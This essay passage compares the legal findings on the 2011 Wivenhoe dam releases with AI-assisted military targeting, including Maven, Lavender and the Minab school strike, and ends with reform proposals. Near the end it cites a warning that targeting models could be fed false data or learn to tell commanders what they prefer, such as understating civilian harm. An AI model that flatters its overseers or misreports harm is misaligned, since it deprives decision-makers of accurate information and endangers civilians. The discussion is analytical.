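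The rain exceeded the forecasts. About 350 to 400 mm fell above the dams from 9 to 11 January. On 11 January, water flowed into Wivenhoe at more than 10,000 cubic metres a second, and the lake rose past 74 m, the level at which the manual made the dam's safety the main concern. The engineers opened the gates further, until the dam was releasing 7,464 cubic metres a second. The river at Moggill peaked at more than 10,400 cubic metres a second, of which between 4,200 and 5,300 came from Wivenhoe.

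### The finding of negligence in 2019

Rodriguez & Sons, a family company whose sports shop had flooded, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, apparently because Queensland had no law for such group claims at the time. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), Justice Beech-Jones found all three defendants liable for their engineers' negligence. He later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State.

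The defendants argued that rain forecasts were too uncertain to determine releases. The judge replied that the manual had largely settled that debate. The manual mentioned rainfall forecasts twelve times and required engineers to use them to predict the lakes' levels, while acknowledging that the forecasts could be wrong. In the judge's view, a competent engineer could have rejected the eight-day forecast as unreliable but had to use the four-day one.

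According to the judge, the engineers had instead based their releases on rain that had already fallen and planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead. They had also given keeping bridges open priority over protecting the city. Throughout the flood, they never decided on a release large enough to submerge a bridge. The defendants said that the manual tied each strategy to the lake's actual level, not its predicted level. Even on that reading, the strategy of keeping bridges open should have ended on the morning of 8 January, when the lake at Wivenhoe rose above 68.5 m.

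The claimants relied on Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer from Utah, to show what careful engineers would have done. He simulated ten other ways of running the dams, and the defendants' lawyers questioned him for 22 days. The judge at first strongly suspected that hindsight had influenced Christensen's work, but Christensen's answers gradually persuaded him otherwise. The judge accepted three of the simulations.

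The court gave the engineers' own accounts little weight. Malone accepted that he couldn't remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. The judge found Ayre and Tibaldi unreliable and didn't accept their evidence on disputed points without independent support. The surviving situation reports and model runs didn't contain all the engineers' reasons. If the engineers had recorded how they read the manual before each release, the court could have compared those reasons with the forecasts at the time.

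### The reversal in 2021

SunWater and the State settled with the claimants before the appeal, leaving Seqwater to pursue it alone. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm. In September, three judges overturned the finding against Seqwater.

| Issue | Trial, 2019 | Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How to read the manual | As an objective standard for the engineers' conduct | As a practical document, asking which readings were reasonably open to engineers |
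| Rain forecasts | Engineers had to use them | Engineers had to take them into account |
| Predicting the lake's level | Assume that no water is released | Engineers could count the releases they expected to make |
| Stopping releases on 2 January | Negligent | Not negligent |
| Standard of care | That of a reasonably competent flood engineer | A more lenient standard for public authorities |

Seqwater therefore lost its argument that engineers could rely solely on rain that had already fallen, but it won the one about releases, which greatly affected what the forecasts implied.

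On the evening of 7 January, Wivenhoe could take about 790 million cubic metres more before its level reached 74 m. The trial judge calculated that, with the water already on its way, another 130 to 145 mm of rain would fill that space. All reasonable rainfall estimates from the four-day forecast were higher, so he saw a serious risk of large releases later.

That calculation assumed that the gates stayed shut and, as with Schedule A, the prediction holds only for the releases it assumes. Ayre planned to raise releases gradually to about 1,200 cubic metres a second. Four days at that rate would remove about 415 million cubic metres, equivalent to about 74 mm of rain running off the catchment. Filling the lake would then take more than 200 mm of rain, instead of the 130 to 145 mm needed with the gates shut. Malone had reported a range of 140 to 300 mm, so the lower figure is at the bottom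 of his range and the higher one is well inside it. The danger remained, but it was much less certain.

The findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on the assumption of no releases, so they were overturned when that assumption was rejected. The claimants then argued that the engineers' conduct failed even the lenient standard.

### The standard for public authorities

Section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act sets a more lenient test than reasonable care. It protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The trial judge had held that the section didn't apply to this claim, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that it did. The court used four grades of conduct to explain how the section's test differs from reasonable care.

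| What the engineers might have done | Liable under ordinary negligence? | Liable under section 36? |
|---|---|---|
| Took the best course, though it might foreseeably do harm | No | No |
| Made an error of judgement that some would have avoided, but acted reasonably | No | No |
| Did something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Yes | No |
| Did something that the court can't envisage anyone in their position considering reasonable | Yes | Yes |

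The third row made a difference on 9 January. Under questioning, Malone had agreed that by 11:00 that day the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges accepted this as a concession based on what he knew at the time. They also said he should have changed strategy before the engineers met that afternoon. But Ayre was in charge and Malone had helped to arrange the meeting, so waiting for it wasn't so unreasonable that no dam operator could defend it.

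The claimants also had no testimony about what other dam operators would consider indefensible, because the trial had concerned ordinary care. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), a law firm's commentary, stresses how much the section requires a claimant to prove. The judges added that four experienced engineers appeared to have agreed on each step, which counted against the claim.

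It also helped Seqwater that the engineers had different employers. Seqwater was responsible for Malone and Tibaldi, but the strategy they followed came from Ayre, who worked for SunWater. The court therefore asked whether it was indefensible for Seqwater's engineers to follow Ayre's strategy, rather than whether the strategy was right. When organisations share control like this, each can have a good defence even if the overall plan was poor.

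### Why departing from the manual was not enough

Both courts held that departing from the manual was not automatically negligent. The trial judge said that the manual didn't impose strict liability, so an engineer who followed a reasonable but mistaken reading in good faith might not be at fault. He found no such case among the actions he criticised. The appeal judges held that the manual didn't create legally enforceable standards. It contained both instructions and guidance for professional judgement.

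Malone's shift on 6 January shows how someone could depart from the manual without being negligent. He planned to open a gate that evening, then put it off because a tributary was rising and might flood a bridge. The lake was at most 16 cm above the lowest level at which the engineers could open the gates, and more than 95% of its flood storage was still free. Even if the delay broke the manual's rules, the appeal judges thought it was reasonable. A check against the manual would have recorded a departure, but a court also had to consider how much danger the delay created at the time.

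Following the manual wouldn't have guaranteed protection from liability either. Under Queensland law, a dam owner who followed the manual's procedures escaped liability only for acts done honestly and without negligence. Liability for those acts passed to the State.

The claimants asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to hear a further appeal. It refused on 12 April 2022 because it didn't consider the case suitable for examining section 36, according to the legal publication Hearsay. The refusal left the 2021 judgment in place without deciding whether it was right. The claimants kept what they had obtained from SunWater and the State but received nothing for Seqwater's half. An earlier Queensland judgment had confined section 36 to breaches of duties set by statute, so the 2021 judgment matters beyond this flood. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*,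 written by lawyers for the Queensland government, says that public authorities now have more scope to defend negligence claims.

### Hindsight in the two courts

Both courts knew the danger of judging the engineers by the outcome. The trial judge accepted that the engineers had worked under great stress and might have made honest mistakes, but he blamed them for the whole approach they had followed for days rather than for decisions made quickly under pressure.

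The appeal judges placed more weight on what nobody could have known. On 7 January and for most of 9 January, it wasn't clear that the city would flood. The tributaries below the dam later carried about 5,800 cubic metres a second past Moggill at their peak, so parts of Brisbane and Ipswich would have flooded even if Wivenhoe had released nothing. In two of the simulations that the trial judge accepted, the peak at Moggill fell from about 10,700 to 8,300 cubic metres a second, still more than twice the flow at which damage begins. Better decisions could have spared some buildings, but many others would have flooded whatever the engineers did.

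The Grand Forks forecast was 5 feet too low, but that doesn't show that forecasters should have predicted 54 feet. It is fairer to criticize them for explaining the uncertainty poorly, because they could have explained it better without knowing how high the river would rise.

### From these floods to AI systems

Probabilities would have helped in both places. Officials at Grand Forks needed to know how likely the river was to top their defences, and the engineers at Wivenhoe needed to know how likely the lake was to pass 74 m under each release plan. A figure such as 10% or 60% would have given the courts something more definite to assess than a range of rainfall. The decision whether to close a bridge to protect the city would still have depended on the manual's priorities.

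The manual left engineers to decide whether to count future releases. In software, a programmer has to choose one assumption or the other. The deploying organisation could examine that choice before any storm, which is better than reconstructing four engineers' thinking years later. But the software would apply the same assumption every time, so a mistake could affect every dam that used it.

The appeal judges gave weight to the consensus among the four engineers, who had long experience and different employers. Agreement among four copies of one AI model would be weaker evidence, because a shared fault could make them all agree.

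The Brisbane engineers devised their own releases, so the courts didn't have to decide what happens when a person approves a schedule recommended by software. They also didn't have to decide how much an operator may rely on a model that nobody can fully explain. No software developer was a defendant, so the judgments don't cover defective forecasts as products. Section 36 protects only public authorities, so a private hospital or an AI company sued in Queensland would have to meet the ordinary standard of care.

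## Military targeting: estimates, approvals and investigations

Before an air strike, military planners predict how many civilians it might kill or injure, and the prediction helps determine who may approve the strike. The actual toll is much harder to check than a river's peak, which a gauge can record, because investigators may never reach the bombed street to count the dead.

### How planners estimate the harm

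Collateral damage is harm to civilians and their property from an attack on a military target. In a 2012 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the US method for estimating it. Planners work through up to five levels and stop at the first that shows a low risk.

| Level | What planners do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the target and look for civilian buildings within reach of the weapon's effects |
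| 2 | Compare the distance to those buildings with the danger radius for that class of weapon |
| 3 | Look for a particular weapon and fuse that would do less damage nearby |
| 4 | Refine the result using the construction of the buildings and the direction of attack |
| 5 | Estimate the number of civilian casualties |

In simplified form, the level 5 estimate multiplies the floor area within the weapon's reach by the assumed number of people per square metre and the share of them the weapon would kill or injure. The assumed density depends on the type of building and the time of day. Suppose a clinic of 600 square metres is assumed to hold five people per 100 square metres by day and one per 100 at night. If the weapon would kill or injure a quarter of them, the estimate is 7.5 people by day and 1.5 at night.

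The method leaves out passers-by whom the planners don't know about, weapons that malfunction, explosions of ammunition stored at the target, and people who die weeks later because the strike cut off their water. Above all, it depends on the target being what the planners think it is. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the planners will treat the people inside as soldiers and may estimate zero civilian casualties even if they calculate correctly.

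### What a casualty threshold controls

A casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander must refer the strike to someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians reportedly needed the defence secretary's approval. With a threshold of five, the commander could approve the strike near the clinic at night but not by day.

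The threshold does not determine whether a strike is lawful. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so killing two civilians to destroy an empty truck could be illegal whatever the threshold.

A threshold also applies to each strike separately. A thousand strikes with an estimate of 0.4 deaths each would all pass a threshold of one death, but together they would be expected to kill about 400 people. An estimate of 0.4 might also mean a 2% chance of killing 20 people and a 98% chance of killing nobody. A 95% range for that strike would run from zero to zero, so the commander needs to see the 2% chance of 20 deaths in addition to the range.

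Governments can change who approves strikes without changing how they estimate the harm. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), for example, more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and widened the categories of target.

### What Maven adds

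Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in the system by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

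*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, gives an invented example of what such software can do with the newest AI models. The software presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. An analyst picks a target, and the software proposes combinations of aircraft and weapons. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The only weapon available has a larger blast radius, so the software provides a new collateral damage estimate.

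The confidence level could mislead a commander in the same way as the 97% next to Schedule A. Software might be 95% confident that an image shows a building of military design, but that figure doesn't measure how likely it is that soldiers still use the building.

The Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior American officials cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), says people make the final decisions about what to attack and when.

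Press reports don't fully agree on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic makes and Palantir built into Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The reports may differ partly over when a point of interest becomes a target, which neither explains.

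Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that monitors civilian casualties, quotes a former head of the agency that took over Maven, who said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who chose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If rechecking one target took one person an hour, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 people half an hour each, or 20 people 50 hours each.

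### From the database to the death toll

A strike passes through several checks, and each relies on something that may be false.

| Step | What the check relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target file | The building is still what the file says | The army moved out and a school moved in |
| Casualty estimate | The usual number of people will be there | A family comes home after the planners finish |
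| Review | The reviewer has time and separate evidence | The reviewer has seconds and sees only the software's output |
| Approval | The estimate sends the strike to the right commander | An estimate that is too low keeps it with a junior one |
| Last look | Someone can see the site and stop the attack | Nobody is watching when the missile arrives |
| Assessment | Someone can count the dead | Nobody visits the site |

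These failures are linked. A wrong entry in the target file lowers the casualty estimate, and fewer senior people examine a strike with a low estimate, so the worst errors may receive the least scrutiny.

### Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military reportedly used to identify suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that they spent about 20 seconds on each, often only confirming that the target was male. They estimated that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, which would be 3,700 people, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

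Israel's military rejects this description. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must check each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't test their account against the military's logs. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, relies on the magazine for its account of the 20-second reviews. Human Rights Watch has also researched four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

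The same magazine described a rough way of estimating how many people were in a house. If the army thought half the residents of a neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so the house probably held ten people or none. The estimate could be right on average across the neighbourhood but wrong for nearly every house. If a senior commander had to approve only strikes with an estimate above seven people, strikes on these houses would not need that approval, including the half that would hit ten people.

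### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

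Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's report. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the Associated Press (2026) found in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed a playground and separate walls and entrances. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained.

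Investigators also found that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on AI, according to Bloomberg's sources. The staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This is an omission error, a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company reportedly built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

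Three sources gave CNN a different account, which The New Arab relays in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and staff ignored them for "expediency". The difference affects who is to blame, because an inquiry has to ask who decided to go ahead despite the alerts or, if there were none, who led the staff to expect them. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of the file and nothing flagged the playground.

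| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Yes, according to officials and preliminary findings, but without a formal admission |
| Why was the school a target? | Officials blame an outdated military classification, which fits the satellite images |
| Did time pressure contribute? | Officials say the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets |
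| Did AI contribute? | Officials say staff relied on it too heavily |
| Did AI propose the school as a target? | Unresolved |
| Who approved the strike, and what did they see? | Not public |

*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) states that Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended striking the school. Other summaries of Bloomberg's reporting don't include this, and The New Indian Express stresses that nothing published shows an AI system independently deciding to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle whether the human had any reason to doubt the target. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and military experts told Semafor that nobody knew whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite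 images.

Even the reported death toll varies. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and a UN fact-finding mission reported 157. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers.

In October 2026, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). According to Bloomberg, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff they intended to hold back the investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

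### "No way of knowing"

The Minab report may eventually show what AI contributed, but in an earlier case the military says it can't find out what part AI played. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that machine learning had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. His brother says the family received no compensation from the US military.

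When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. The first answer is therefore weak evidence that AI wasn't used, since investigators who can't tell which strikes used AI would find no indication of it either way.

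Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that the assessors didn't examine the technology used to choose the target. If decision records had named the software and saved its output, assessors could have identified its role in minutes. Analysts could also have compared civilian deaths in strikes that used AI with deaths in strikes that didn't.

### The offices that were supposed to check

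The Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan was meant to improve such assessments. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, including a shared data platform and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May on the plan's implementation.

By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding the data platform, lost or reassigned many of the staff, and stopped holding steering committee meetings. None of the objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline. These cuts contributed to the shortfall,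 as did slow hiring and weak guidance.

The watchdog concluded that the department may not comply with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. It asked for a plan to ensure compliance, but the department's policy chief disagreed that one was needed. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the watchdog's report a "whitewash".

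The missing platform affects what the military can know about its own strikes. The Intercept also reports that the top commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and that the defunded database could have helped. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant can sort reports faster, but it can't interview witnesses whom nobody has contacted. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that some of the programme may return.

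Without reliable counts of civilian deaths, nobody can test casualty estimates the way a bank tests its loss forecasts. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, without visiting sites or interviewing witnesses, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars says that at least 258 civilians may have died in Yemen. If planners' estimates had totalled 150 deaths, they would look accurate against the first figure and more than 40% too low against the second.

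### Precautions, mistakes and responsibility

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm
- refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military

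The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own rules also require precautions to protect civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible under the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force can't create time pressure by choosing a fast, AI-enabled method and then use that pressure to excuse skipped checks.

Speed has real military value against a mobile missile launcher, which may fire or disappear within minutes, but it is a much weaker reason not to recheck a building that had stood in the same place for years. Rechecking 1,000 fixed targets at an hour each would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour day, and the attackers chose the day the war began.

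An honest mistake can protect an individual from criminal conviction, because the war crime of deliberately attacking civilians requires intent. An officer who sincerely believed the school was a barracks did not intend to attack children, but that belief doesn't show that anyone took feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a different war crime at Minab, launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. Its report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

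Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If everyone from the database manager to the missile crew made an honest mistake, the doctrine doesn't apply. Commanders can still be liable for their own decisions. A commander who knew that a system misidentified 10% of people and still allowed 20-second reviews would have trouble calling the result an unforeseeable error.

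A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation if that conduct broke international law, even if no individual is found guilty. This rule suits a case in which an analyst's note went to the wrong system, an order shortened the reviews and an office lost its staff, because the state is responsible for all three. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state as well as the individual. Even if it does, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a file that nobody had updated for years.

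### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous ones that engage targets a person has selected. Maven doesn't fire weapons, so according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive doesn't apply to it. They think this exclusion is based on the false assumption that people keep their judgement as long as software only advises them.

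The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but did not extend it to decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the war with Iran began, still describe that extension as a change to be made. The gap is in policy rather than law, because the legal duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it.

### Could these tools protect civilians?

People made the same kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. Software could catch such errors by comparing every target with recent images, school registers and online maps, without the fatigue that affects people reviewing hundreds of files. Such a program could have found the evidence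 that existed in the Minab case.

AI could also help planners choose less destructive options. It can compare many more weapons, angles and times of day than a person can, and recalculate the estimate when people arrive. The first missile struck the school at about 10:45 a.m., when schools are full. The abandoned 2022 plan called for real-time maps of where civilians are, which would be difficult to maintain by hand. If 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, an army could assign hundreds of the others to verification.

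One argument against these tools is that armies don't use the time this way. The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff as it expanded its use of Maven. Software can also spread one bad entry to every user at once. Its accuracy may vary with the terrain, and Airwars reports that Maven's can fall below 30% in the desert. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an enemy could feed the software false data, and that a model might learn to produce answers commanders prefer, for example by understating civilian harm.

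Whether faster targeting software reduces the number of mistaken strikes depends partly on whether it adds strikes or only brings them forward. Suppose a slow process chooses a civilian site by mistake 2% of the time, and software halves this to 1%. If the software lets the army make 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from two to ten. If the army would have made 1,000 strikes anyway over a longer war, the number falls from 20 to ten. Supporters tend to assume the second case and critics the first. Airwars found that the campaign in Iran hit far more sites in its opening days than any recent American or Israeli campaign, which supports the critics' assumption, but a single war can't show what would have happened without the software.

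### Four sets of reforms

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep the tools and regulate them. They want Directive 3000.09 to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, legal reviews, and logs that include the model's written reasoning. They also want more testing, purchasing standards and training.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons and studied how governments buy military AI. It treats the purchase as a point at which a government must secure commitments to responsible use. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that AI should support, but not replace, the decisions of the people who carry the legal duties, because the law requires human judgements about particular attacks.

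Human Rights Watch goes furthest, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until there are safeguards, including meaningful human control over speed and scale. It also wants governments to disclose AI's role in their use of force and give victims a way to obtain redress.

| Proposal | What it might have changed at Minab | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
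| IAPS: named person, full review, logs | Someone would have had to check the file, and investigators could see what that person saw | With 1,000 targets a day, the named person may take the blame without having had time to check |
| SIPRI: conditions at purchase | A contract could have required warnings about old data | Staff can ignore warnings |
| Red Cross: AI supports human judgement | Planners would have had to judge the site for themselves | An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target can claim to have used judgement |
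| Human Rights Watch: moratorium | Planners could not have relied on Maven to catch errors | The database would still have been wrong, and armies at war are unlikely to agree |

An advantage of the moratorium is that it does not rely on the good faith of a hurried reviewer. But it would also stop uses that might protect civilians, unless governments allowed software that can only remove targets from a list. That exception seems sensible, because losing a target through a mistaken removal is less serious than the civilian deaths that a mistaken addition can cause.

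A simpler rule would address what went wrong at Minab more directly. Approval to strike a fixed target could lapse unless someone has compared recent images with the target's file, just as approval for a dam release can lapse when the forecast gets too old. This would slow the first day of a war, and a government that wants 1,000 strikes in 24 hours would have to pay for enough analysts to check the images.

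A narrower measure in the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete, and in October its official position was that the work was still going on. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of civilian-harm investigations.
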